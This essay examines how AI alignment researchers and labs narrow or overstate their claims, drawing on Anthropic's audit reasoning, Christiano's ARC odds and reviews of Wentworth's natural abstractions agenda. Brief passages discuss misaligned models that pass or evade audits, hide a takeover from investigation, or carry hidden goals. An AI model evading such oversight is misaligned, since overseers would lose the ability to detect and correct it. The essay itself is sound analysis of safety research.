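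The two hypotheses are linked, as another invented example shows. Suppose an aligned model always passes the audits and a misaligned one has a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If one training attempt in five produces an aligned model, developers will need about four attempts to get a model that passes, and that model will have an 83 per cent chance of being aligned. If only one attempt in fifty does, they will need about 14 attempts, and the chance falls to 29 per cent. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to doubt the model that finally passes. Anthropic also worries that repeated retraining may select for models that can evade the audits.

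The essay's summary is bolder than the rest. It says that "we can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment", and that this work could almost entirely remove the risk of unwittingly giving misaligned systems the chance to do severe harm. Anyone who read only the summary would miss the doubts. But the hypotheses follow on the same page, just before the essay first mentions that Anthropic is hiring, so most applicants would probably see them.

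### An ambitious bet with odds attached

The clearest labelling comes from Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit. ARC wants to find mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, precise enough to predict how a network will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, calls this "an ambitious bet" and gives his odds:

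- There is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.
- ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before then.
- Its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6.

The last figure shows that Christiano means a relative cut when he describes the benefit as reducing risk by "a couple percent". A fall from 20 per cent to 19.6 is a relative cut of 2 per cent, whereas a cut of two percentage points would take the risk to 18 per cent. The figure can also be used to check his statement that success would cut the risk "by a lot". If ARC's work has a 10 per cent chance of success and would help only by succeeding, and if nobody else would have succeeded without it, then success must cut the risk by about a fifth to give an expected cut of 2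 per cent.

Christiano splits the technical bet into two claims. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network was. He also says that if ARC is wrong, it may well find out within 6 to 12 months. He gives these odds in a post that also advertises two jobs, so recruits saw them.

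Readers on the forum where the post appeared cited these details in their objections. One asked how existing methods could "scale" to superhuman AI when today's models already misbehave. Christiano answered that "break down" meant developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. This definition makes the claim about existing methods more modest than it first sounded, but he kept the same odds and hadn't claimed that today's models were aligned. The post's review of the field begins with the statement that they aren't.

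Another reader thought two of Christiano's probabilities conflicted. Christiano had put the chance of a takeover at roughly 20 to 30 per cent, but also thought developers could easily fail even if existing methods could work in principle. He replied that people might still avoid a takeover by inventing new methods, or by agreeing not to build AI they can't control. OpenAI's announcement contained no probabilities, so nobody could have raised this objection to it.

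A third reader asked what ARC's explanation of a chess-playing AI would look like. Christiano said that people couldn't tell from reading it that the AI wasn't trying to win certain games, but that it would give a lower estimate of the AI's chance of winning them. Similarly, he said, during a takeover attempt it might give a high probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong. He conceded that this fails if the AI could hide the takeover from any investigation, and called the idea "far from bulletproof". He also said that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

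One commenter objected to a part of Christiano's case that the odds don't cover. The commenter argued that whether a system is aligned depends on what people want and on their situation, so a complete account of the network's calculations still wouldn't show whether it is aligned. In the post, Christiano supports his belief that success would transform alignment mainly with one example and his long experience with the subject. He was much more careful to state the risk of failing to find explanations than the risk that the explanations wouldn't help enough.

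Shapira had to begin his criticism of OpenAI by asking what "superalignment" meant. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections in its risk report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Christiano's critics could address his definitions and numbers directly. The labels probably helped, but he was also writing for a specialist forum where at least two commenters welcomed him back, and he answered many of the questions himself.

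## Is the shift bad faith, or how early research normally talks?

The four conditions establish whether a shift happened, but not why. The director who told a critic that interpretability was only ever one useful source of evidence may have been covering up an exaggeration, or may have been working out for the first time what the institute could defend. Researchers in young fields often narrow their claims under criticism, so doing so is weak evidence of bad faith. Repeating the broader claim to the next donor would be much stronger evidence.

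### Narrowing a claim can be good science

Imre Lakatos, whose "protective belt" Boudry borrowed, treated constant revision as a normal part of science. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) calls the claims inside the belt a programme's "hard core", which its researchers have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and the belt covered matters such as the number of planets. The institute's hard core might be that an AI's goals leave readable traces inside its network. The belief that today's tools can find those traces in any model is only an assumption, which the institute could drop without giving up on interpretability.

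Lakatos counted a revision as progress if the new theory predicted something the old one didn't and at least some of the new predictions came true. He contrasted this with a "content-decreasing" reinterpretation, which removes a contradiction just by changing what the words mean. Suppose the institute's tools miss a planted goal. The team could propose that the tools fail whenever training spreads a goal over many layers of the network, and predict which of ten new models they will fail on. That claim is narrower than "our tools find hidden goals", but tests on the ten models could prove it wrong. Or the team could say it had meant "our tools find some hidden goals", which fits the failure and almost any later result.

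Lakatos used an imaginary example in lectures to show how much revision this allows. A planet strays from its predicted orbit, so an astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is pulling it. No telescope finds that planet, so the astronomer proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, and the astronomer blames the satellite's instruments. Each explanation gives other people something new to check. Although a hostile observer would hear three excuses, Lakatos was willing to call the series progress as long as some of the checks succeeded.

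Lakatos had found a less healthy pattern in mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes his study of the rule that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube obeys the rule, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender can restrict the rule to solids without hollows, then to solids without tunnels, and so on until it covers only the solids that obey it. Researchers could narrow an agenda's central claim in the same way, until they promise only that their method will make AI safe in the cases where the method works.

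It can be hard to tell the two patterns apart during a dispute. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number, if hydrogen's is 1. Chlorine's was 35.5. Prout's supporters replied that the samples must be impure and spent decades trying to purify them better. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation, and the word "pure" must have looked like a way to avoid refutation. But chlorine turned out to be a mixture of two forms that behave alike in chemical reactions and have weights very close to 35 and 37. About three quarters of it is the lighter form, so the average is 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5.

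Prout also knew about the awkward measurements, said from the start that impurities could explain them, and hoped that somebody would "verify or refute" his conclusions. Lakatos pointed out that the figure for chlorine didn't contradict Prout's claim until somebody spelled out the assumption that chlorine was a pure element. He remarked that physicists rarely state their theories precisely enough for a critic to catch them. Criticism often leads researchers to make a claim precise, so an honest researcher may well first state the modest version in reply to an objection.

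Lakatos's standard is less helpful for judging the promises that accompany a research programme. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and, in Lakatos's view, ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The institute could likewise make one correct prediction after another about small models without getting any closer to verifying a superhuman AI. Its research would be making progress by that standard even though its adverts were still exaggerated.

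The standard also doesn't specify when researchers should stop. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos argued for treating young programmes leniently because they may need decades to get going. He didn't think it dishonest to stick with a failing programme and try to revive it. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard that never requires anyone to stop hardly differs from "anything goes", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open. But Lakatos did say that honesty requires researchers to "keep the record public". On this view, the institute can pursue a failing agenda for years without being dishonest, provided its donors hear about the failures. The donors can then decide whether to keep paying.

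### Words that people use before they can define them

Scientists used the word "temperature" long before they could say exactly what a thermometer measured. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, is a history of the problem. To measure temperature with mercury, you need to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter, but you can't find that out without already knowing the temperature. NYU lecture notes on the book describe air, mercury and alcohol as rivals for the true thermometer. One test was to mix equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees and see whether the thermometer read 50. But this assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

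Even the boiling point of water was in doubt. Water can boil by bubbling steadily, hissing or erupting all at once, and according to further notes from NYU, pure water has reached 112.2 degrees at normal pressure before boiling. The Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to bring some order to the subject, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Scientists made progress by using imperfect thermometers to develop better ones, then using those to correct the earlier readings, a process Chang calls "epistemic iteration".

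The philosopher Uljana Feest has studied the same stage of research in psychology. Psychologists noticed that people who did badly on ordinary memory tests could still do well on "priming" tests, which check whether something they saw earlier affects a later response. This gave them good reason to believe in a separate "implicit" memory before they had a clear concept of it. Feest told Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, that this is "a very normal part of research". Until the concept is clearer, psychologists can temporarily define implicit memory by the priming tests in order to study it further. An AI lab could likewise say that, for now, "aligned" means passing a particular set of tests. This becomes a problem if the lab later drops "for now" and announces that it knows how to align AI.

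Calling research exploratory doesn't excuse everything, though. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer (2025) criticize the idea that researchers may run invalid statistical tests, or report only the results they like, as long as they label the work exploratory. They point out that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment. They want exploration to be systematic and its assumptions to be as transparent as possible.

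In HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", a researcher finds a pattern in some data and then presents the same data as confirming it. Something similar can happen to an agenda's goals. If an institute sets out to verify superhuman AI, produces a good debugging tool, and then says the tool was the aim all along, it makes a failed attempt look like a success.

A word that everyone uses loosely isn't evidence of bad faith. The director's use of "verify" is more suspicious, because the director used it confidently in the advert and became cautious only in a letter to a critic. If the director hadn't known yet what the tools could do, both texts should have sounded unsure.

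### When the modest claim is the one they want

Some proponents are happy to defend only the motte, the modest claim, although Shackel's metaphor assumes that nobody wants to stay there. Defenders of effective altruism complain that when they ask people to spend some of their resources on doing as much good as possible, critics attack utilitarianism, a far more demanding theory. When the defenders reply that they never asked anyone to accept utilitarianism, the critics accuse them of retreating. One defender calls this a "schmotte-and-bailey", because the critic has invented the ambitious claim and mistaken the real one for a retreat.

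It helps to ask whether the proponent would be satisfied if you accepted only the modest claim, and whether their request depends on the ambitious one. Suppose a donor tells the institute's director, "I agree that your tools provide some evidence, and I'll pay for that." If the director gladly accepts and removes superhuman AI from the advert, the modest claim is probably the one the institute cares about. But if the budget makes sense only for a project that will verify superhuman AI, the institute needs the ambitious claim whatever the director says. The budget is usually better evidence than the director's answer, because it is written down and anyone can claim to be satisfied.

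Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA does well on this test, because the programme now funds the mathematical tools and cybersecurity projects that the thesis describes. By contrast, the claim that a system which really is safe has a proof of its safety could not justify spending the $1 trillion that Tegmark and Omohundro suggested.

### An accusation that nobody can answer

*Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the shift happens but warns that people who make the accusation can end up dismissing any evidence against it. In its example, a critic says that the forum's "rationalists" want people to base all their thinking on explicit calculations. A defender produces articles in which rationalists also recommend using emotion and intuition, and the critic replies that those are just the motte. Any further article would get the same reply, so nothing the rationalists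 have published can change the critic's mind. The author remembers several discussions that the concept made worse and none that it improved.

The critic is right to be wary of the articles, since a group acting in bad faith would publish them too. But then the critic has to let some other evidence count in the group's favour. A critic of the institute could say in advance, for example, that a corrected advert would settle the matter.

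*Mottes, Baileys, Strawmen, and Cherry Groves* (2021) describes the accusation from the side of the accused. Its author denied that critical race theorists as a group hold an extreme view that their opponents attribute to them, and was then accused of retreating to the motte. The author replied that the theorists had never been in the bailey. Whether they had been is a factual question, which a critic can't answer by quoting one extreme professor.

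An accusation is easier to answer when it identifies a speaker and an occasion. The LessWrong post *the fast takeoff motte bailey* presents its charge as a meme, aimed at people who expect AI's abilities to rise very suddenly. A commenter asked for an example of someone making the shift. One reply mentioned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, and a set of conversations in 2021 that readers could at least look up.

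### Benefiting from a misunderstanding

None of this excuses a proponent who profits from a misunderstanding without correcting it. Suppose a second institute has only ever described its tools as one source of evidence. A newspaper reports that they can verify superhuman AI, and a donor who has read the article sends a large cheque. The second director has written nothing false and did not plan the misunderstanding, but knows what the donor believes and could correct it with a short email. If the director chooses to cash the cheque without sending that email, the donor would have good reason to feel cheated.

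The director's responsibility depends on whether they knew about the misunderstanding, gained from it and could easily have corrected it. A director who never saw the article isn't at fault.

A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggests testing people who say privately that they reject their group's extreme claim by asking them to say so in the group's own channel. The commenter becomes suspicious if they refuse, and more so if the next day they share someone else's post making the extreme claim. Another commenter compares such people to the "good cop" in an interrogation, who benefits from the bad cop's threats. A refusal isn't proof of bad faith, because a junior researcher may be afraid to contradict an employer in public, though that excuse is weaker for a director.

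The post mentions the youth organisations of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than the parties do. The author guesses that some of this is deliberate and some is just because the members are young. Since nobody can tell how much is deliberate, the parties can deny responsibility.

### Lying, negligence and overconfidence

The first institute's advert would mislead applicants equally whether the director was lying, careless or sincerely wrong. The difference matters for how far people should trust the director afterwards:

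| | What the director believed | Evidence that would suggest it | What to distrust in future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The tools would probably never verify a superhuman AI | Internal emails or forecasts that contradict the advert | Anything the director says without proof |
| Negligence | Nothing definite, because nobody had checked the advert | Text copied from an old advert, and a quick correction after a complaint | Wording that nobody has checked |
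| Honest overconfidence | The tools would do it | The same confident claim to colleagues, donors and critics | The director's forecasts |

Overconfidence doesn't easily explain a retreat. A director who believes that the tools will verify a superhuman AI should say so to a critic too, as Omohundro did when he kept insisting that his approach was "not optional". But people under pressure may fall back on what they can prove while still believing the rest, and they don't always notice. One commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* reports doing this in private thought. The commenter had accepted a philosopher's argument that there is no single place in the mind where consciousness comes together, but still sometimes reasoned as if there were. The commenter thinks that shouting "Motte and bailey!" at someone in this state will probably just put them on the defensive.

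The director can plead negligence for running the advert the first time, but not for running it again after a critic has shown them that it contradicts the letter.

### Does a good cause excuse it?

Some campaigners defend a mild form of the shift. In 2025, a LessWrong user called Raemon posted *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, which is partly about the slogan of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI researchers. Readers may accept the slogan but worry about what campaigners will ask for next, such as a huge regulator that stifles technology without solving the problem. Raemon thinks it is unacceptable to ignore that worry or to avoid every slogan that might cause it.

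Raemon says MIRI mostly follows the post's advice to "be clear on what the bailey is", since MIRI openly says that people should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. Many readers will dislike that demand, but they can learn of it before endorsing the slogan. In return, Raemon asks people who agree with a simple statement but fear where it leads to give its supporters some, but not unlimited, slack.

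One commenter objects that the post's examples from ordinary politics aren't motte-and-baileys, because the controversial claim is a further conclusion, not a bolder version of the modest one. The same is true of a slogan about extinction followed by a demand for a regulator. A campaigner who hides the demand is at fault, but hasn't switched between two versions of one claim.

The commenter who recommended putting two true messages side by side on television goes further than Raemon. The commenter would avoid outright falsehoods but calls "mild motte-and-bailey" part of the wisest available path for AI safety campaigning, because it can turn a broad coalition of worried people into a "battering ram".

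Even on its own terms, the tactic may not work for long. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vague slogan wins 60 per cent support and a candid one wins 45 per cent. Once the public learns what the vague slogan left out, its support falls to 30 per cent for good. If the chance of this is 10 per cent in each campaign, expected support in the first campaign is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57 per cent

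By the seventh campaign, there is about a 52 per cent chance that the public has found out, and expected support is about 44 per cent, slightly less than the candid slogan would win. The tactic therefore suits a single vote better than a long effort, and Raemon expects a long effort. Raemon thinks humanity will have to do some "pretty nuanced things", and that this requires a few dozen government and company leaders to reach a lasting understanding of the problem.

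The calculation also leaves out the coalition's own members. People who signed a narrow statement in good faith would be used to push for policies they may oppose, which is close to what Dean Ball complained about. Anyone can also use the commenter's excuse that the moment is exceptional. Somebody who thinks delaying AI will lead to millions of deaths could use it to justify misleading slogans for the other side. Campaigners can reasonably choose which true thing to say first, but that doesn't entitle them to rely on a false impression and keep quiet about it.

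### How much should each piece of evidence count?

A rough calculation shows why the institute's next funding appeal matters more than its reply to the critic. All the figures are invented, and "bad faith" means that the director knows the ambitious claim is misleading. Suppose a critic starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of this. The director then answers criticism with a narrower claim. The critic thinks that a director acting in bad faith would do so 90 per cent of the time, and an honest one 70 per cent of the time. The probability of bad faith becomes

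(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24

It has hardly changed, because honest directors narrow their claims almost as often as dishonest ones. Now suppose that the next funding appeal repeats the ambitious claim without mentioning the narrower one. The critic would expect this 60 per cent of the time from a director acting in bad faith, but only 10 per cent of the time from an honest one. The two products in the first calculation, 0.18 and 0.56, give

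(0.18 × 0.6) / (0.18 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 0.1) ≈ 0.66

If the appeal doesn't repeat the claim this way, the probability falls to 12.5 per cent, lower than before the dispute began. This critic can change their mind in either direction, unlike the one who dismissed every article as part of the motte.

The result depends heavily on how often honest directors repeat old claims. If they do it 30 per cent of the time, because busy fundraisers reuse old text, the probability of bad faith after the appeal is only 39 per cent. The critic could then write to the director, quoting both claims, and wait for the next appeal. If a director acting in bad faith would repeat the claim after such a letter 70 per cent of the time, and an honest one 10 per cent, another repetition would raise the probability to about 82 per cent.

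People who agree about all of this evidence can still disagree about the director. Someone who started at 5 per cent instead of 20 would reach only 29 per cent, where the first critic reached 66. Even at 82 per cent, an accusation of bad faith would be wrong almost one time in five. The critic could much more safely say that the institute has twice repeated a claim that its director denied making.

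## How can a critic find out which claim a proponent defends?

The obvious way is to ask, but a question like "Do you stand by your agenda?" only invites a vague yes. The critic has to put particular sentences in front of the proponent. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the proponent's statements, and note the date, author and audience of each.
2. Write out what the main claim could mean, from the strongest reading to the weakest, and number the readings.
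3. Ask the proponent which reading they assert, how confident they are, and which reading their request for money or staff needs.
4. Ask what observation would make them give it up.
5. Aim each objection at a numbered reading.
6. Publish the result together with the proponent's reply.

The invented institute might be claiming that its tools will verify that a superhuman AI has no hidden goals (reading 1), find most hidden goals in the models in use at the time (reading 2), or provide some evidence about a model (reading 3). If the director chooses reading 3, the critic can drop every objection to the other two and ask whether reading 3 alone justifies the institute's budget.

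### Clarifying a claim or replacing it

Proponents who narrow a claim usually say that they are only clarifying it. The philosopher Arne Næss offered a way to check this in *Interpretation and preciseness* (1953). He called one expression more precise than another if it rules out some of the meanings people could reasonably take from the other and adds no new ones. "The meeting is at nine in the morning" is more precise than "the meeting is in the morning". "The meeting is at two in the afternoon" is just as specific, but it is a different claim.

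By this test, the director's letter to the critic didn't clarify the advert. An applicant could reasonably take "verify" to mean a mathematical proof or a very thorough audit. Hardly anyone would take it to mean "provide one useful source of evidence", so the letter replaced the advert's claim with a different one. Næss thought researchers should study people's actual use of words to find out what they mean. A critic could do the same by showing the advert to ten people who have never heard of the dispute and asking them what the institute is promising.

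Næss was also interested in pseudo-agreement, where two people accept the same sentence but understand it differently. A donor and a director may both say that the institute "helps to align AI" and discover only after the grant has run out that they meant different things. If each had picked the intended meaning from a numbered list of readings, they would have noticed the difference before the donor paid.

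### What a speaker takes on

After writing down the readings, the critic needs to know which of them the proponent is committed to. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) treats a commitment as something other people infer from what a person says and does in a discussion, not as a state of mind.

Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) gives the fullest version of this theory, and Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) summarises its rules for retraction. Somebody who asserts a claim has to defend it if asked, but somebody who merely concedes it only has to let the other side use it. If the director says, "Fine, suppose the tools do work on large models," the critic can build on that but can't demand proof of it.

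People may retract assertions, and Krabbe thinks a person who never does so is hardly reasonable. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather will last, because John says that the almanac predicts it. When Olga doubts the almanac, Peter gives it up and cites the weather reports instead. He has then withdrawn his whole argument from the almanac, including the part about John, but he can still maintain that the weather will last. If Olga then attacks John's honesty, she is attacking a straw man.

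Walton and Krabbe also distinguish "light-side" commitments, which people take on openly, from "dark-side" ones, which others can only guess from a person's background and behaviour. A budget that makes sense only for verifying superhuman AI suggests a dark-side commitment to doing so. Walton advises testing such a guess by asking, "Are you committed to this or not?" In some of his formal models, a player who denies a dark-side commitment is penalised by having it moved into the open. This works because the model's rules specify each player's hidden commitments, but a real critic is only guessing and should let the director explain the budget before treating the guess as established.

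### Nine claims in place of one

The natural abstractions agenda is a good test case because several people have questioned its claims in public and its founder, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, has answered them. Wentworth explains the basic idea in *The Plan* (2025) with a box of gas. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows, so after a short time nobody, not even a superintelligence or an alien, can predict what a particular molecule will do. Only a few facts about the whole gas still help with prediction, such as its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules.

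The natural abstraction hypothesis extends the idea to everyday concepts, predicting that many different minds, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same concepts of things like trees and dogs. If so, people might be able to recognise familiar concepts inside an AI. Wentworth plans to understand abstraction well enough to do this reliably, then choose one of the AI's own concepts as a good goal and direct the AI's search for plans towards it.

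In March 2023 Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed Wentworth's agenda in *Natural Abstractions*. They worked through his many posts, checked their understanding with him in person and showed him a draft. They found that people sometimes confused two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions consist of information repeated in many places in the world. For example, you can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but you can't work out a single atom's velocity from a patch on the other side of the gear.

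The reviewers then split the two claims further and added a background assumption, which made nine subclaims:

| | Claim in plain words | Support in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe allows short, useful summaries | Widely accepted in some form |
| 1a | Most minds draw on the same small pool of information | Examples, but no theorem |
| 1b | The pool contains separate concepts, not a continuous range of them | No theorem |
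| 1c | A general-purpose mind can learn any of these concepts | Examples, but no theorem |
| 1d | Humans and AI models both use them | Mixed experimental evidence |
| 2a | Natural abstractions depend only on redundant information | Some support from theorems and proof sketches |
| 2b | Wentworth's proposed definitions capture redundancy | Proof sketches |
| 2c | Most information isn't redundant | Examples, but no theorem |
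| 2d | This is because influences are local, and noise and chaos wipe out details | Informal argument |

Wentworth told the reviewers that he was less confident in claim 2b than in most of the other claims. A critic who attacked "the natural abstraction hypothesis" as a whole would not have learned this.

Each of these subclaims could be true or false by itself. A critic also needs to rank different strengths of the same claim, and can use the review to do so. On the strongest reading of universality, most AI systems will learn human values as a natural abstraction, so even crude alignment methods might work. On a middle reading, AI systems will have simple internal versions of many human concepts, which would at least make interpretability easier. On the weakest, most possible ways of summarising the world are useless, so no sensible mind will learn them. Jenner and colleagues thought the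 weakest reading was clearly true, and presented the strongest only as what might happen in an especially fortunate world. Somebody who "believes in natural abstractions" could therefore mean any of these readings.

### "Basically proven"

Two of the agenda's results had full proofs by the time of the review, which the reviewers had written from Wentworth's sketches. One was the Telephone Theorem, which concerns a chain of variables in which each depends directly only on the one before. Information can be lost at each step but never regained, so the amount that survives falls towards some limit. Wentworth's summary was that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

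In an earlier post, Wentworth had claimed that for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can represent the information that matters far away. He later wrote that if his proofs held up, this claim was "now basically proven". He added that some work remained because he hadn't yet addressed the "dimension" of the summary.

The reviewers agreed that our universe has such summaries, but they objected that the claim was about low dimensionality, which the theorems left out. Suppose, for example, that each player in the telephone game passes on a million digits without a mistake. The theorem holds because all the information is conserved, but the surviving summary is a million digits long. To show that a few numbers are enough, Wentworth needed a further argument about why the real world loses so much information.

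Wentworth basically agreed in a comment reply. He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time and made too strong a claim". He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that whatever survives the chain is low-dimensional in practice. He now thought this was "arguably not true in general at all".

In Krabbe's terms, he retracted a reason and kept the thesis. He could still believe 2c because of examples like the gas, as the reviewers did, but he could no longer cite the theorem as support. A critic who kept attacking "basically proven" after this reply would be in the same position as Olga when she questioned John's honesty. The reply was also an open revision, which the reviewers obtained easily because they had quoted one sentence and named the part that lacked a proof.

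The other proved result is the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Roughly, if a short summary captures everything relevant in a large data set, then most of the data must follow a mathematically convenient pattern. Wentworth had hoped to connect this with redundant information, and had announced a proof. He told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he now thought the statement itself had an 80 per cent chance of being false. This is a model answer to the question about confidence because it gives a probability for a definite statement.

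### Is it too early to be precise?

The reviewers also wanted Wentworth to state his claims and proofs more formally, so that a critic could refute a claim with a single counterexample instead of having to disprove every interpretation of it.

Wentworth argued in his defence that researchers should add formality only "when it's the right formality". He didn't yet know the best way to handle realistic cases, so he had given sketches at the level of detail he expected to survive. He argued that academics often add arbitrary assumptions to turn a sketch into a complete proof, even if those assumptions don't fit reality, because their incentives favour work that is easy to defend. He cared more about finding the right answer quickly.

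He had a real difficulty in mind. The Telephone Theorem describes what happens after infinitely many steps, but people use concepts at ordinary distances. Suppose each player passes on a single bit, a 0 or a 1, and gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time. The chance that the bit is still correct after n steps is

(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

This is about 66 per cent after five steps and 51 per cent after 20. In the infinite limit the bit is completely lost, but a player five places down the line still has a useful clue. The reviewers made the same point about the gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Formalising the infinite case more carefully wouldn't have addressed this point.

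One reviewer answered that this was a good reason not to polish the wrong theorem, but that Wentworth hadn't made clear in his posts that he saw his results this way. Most of the posts suggested that much of the theoretical work was already done. The reviewer also thought that greater precision would help Wentworth reach true and useful results faster, and that researchers who avoid precision may think about important problems for years without producing anything usable. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had "turned out to be more difficult than I expected".

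Wentworth's defence justifies delaying a proof but not the label "basically proven", because a researcher can call something a conjecture without doing any mathematics. The reviewers had asked for more formal proofs, which might have been premature, and for clearer labels, which would have taken him very little effort.

Precision can also let a third person see what two sides still disagree about after they have understood each other. The reviewers objected that Wentworth's definitions depend on how you choose to describe a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of one tells you something about the other, so the system contains redundant information. The reviewers said this redundancy disappears if you instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly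 preferred way of dividing the world into parts. The reviewer who answered was tentatively sceptical, since physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass, and neither side convinced the other.

### A summary that the proponent accepts

Later the same month, Nate Soares of MIRI published a harsher review. He shared the hopes behind the agenda and had pursued something similar, but on close inspection he found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

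His clearest example was Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than individual agents, because a market will sometimes pass up a certain gain. Soares kept asking until he had a case with two people. A stranger offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The stranger then offers a deal in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, each would have been $2 better off. But sensible people would notice this, accept both deals and settle up between themselves, so the example doesn't show that a market of capable reasoners must miss the gain. By Soares's account, Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. Soares wrote it up as a dialogue, and Wentworth said he didn't feel importantly misrepresented at any point in it.

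Without that sentence, a defender could say that Soares had attacked a weak man, and the argument would turn to what Wentworth had meant.

Soares was less successful with the natural abstractions results themselves, which he admitted he hadn't fully understood, but he did get one more concession. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a short summary exists, and Soares argued that the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he hadn't been paying enough attention to it.

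Soares also considered a more charitable reading, in which Wentworth had only meant to offer some beliefs alongside some suggestive mathematics. This reading would have given Wentworth a motte, but according to Soares, he rejected it in a comment on a draft, writing "Nope!" and supplying a quotation.

In the comments, someone who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two remembered him saying, much more modestly, that the mathematics wasn't yet robust. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him such caveats too, but had oversold the results anyway. Wentworth suggested that timing explained part of the difference, because he had talked with Soares more than a year earlier, when his own estimate of the mathematics was at a peak. This is why the procedure begins with dates and audiences. AXRP's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, released in May 2022, may come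 from near the same peak, so a critic shouldn't cite it as his present view without asking him.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

Neither review spent much time on the fourth step. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post from November 2024, began with it, asking when the hypothesis would be refuted by two minds that don't share the same abstractions. The post expected defenders to explain away most failures by pointing to differences in what the two minds can sense, their surroundings, the pressures that shaped them, or their goals. If all four have to be similar, the hypothesis comes close to the claim that identical minds think alike.

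The post illustrates the problem with a game on a six-by-six board. One AI scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably form a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "middle", although they see the same board.

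The first reply, apparently from Wentworth, addressed each of the four excuses. According to the reply, the two minds do need to share mostly the same environment, but they don't need similar senses, goals or pressures. Minds with very different senses may have to be more capable before they converge. For instance, people can't see infrared or radio waves but eventually developed concepts of both. The reply described a lack of convergence between minds with different goals as "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis.

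This answer is much bolder than the post's author had expected, but it applies only if the goals reward fairly general abilities and the minds acquire them. The two AIs in the board game are too narrow to count. Unless both sides agree beforehand on how to measure generality, a defender could blame any failure on narrowness. The reply also included the prediction that weaker minds will each use some of a fixed set of separate concepts, not a continuous range. This is subclaim 1b, for which the reviewers had found no theorem, so it is a good claim for a critic of the hypothesis to test first.

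Other supporters answered differently. When the post's author asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, one of them described it as a claim that certain mathematical conditions lead minds to similar concepts. This supporter would consider the claim disproven if different AI systems met those conditions and didn't converge, but expected it to be true only under restricted assumptions. The post's author had noticed that people in such conversations would readily agree that many systems don't share abstractions, then move on to another part of the hypothesis without counting this against it. The author suggested dropping the name and discussing what each person thinks is true, which numbered readings more or less achieve.

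### Where the agenda's claims stand

Since the reviews, Wentworth's main result has been about "natural latents". A latent is a variable in someone's model of the world that they don't observe directly. The temperature of a gas is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about one part of the gas by observing a distant part, and you can estimate the temperature well even if you leave out any one part.

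Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions but may use different internal variables. They prove that a variable meeting certain conditions in one agent's model can be faithfully expressed in terms of the other's, and that no broader conditions guarantee this without further assumptions. The result is precise and useful but much narrower than universality, because it doesn't establish that humans and AI systems make the same predictions or that the concepts people care about meet the conditions.

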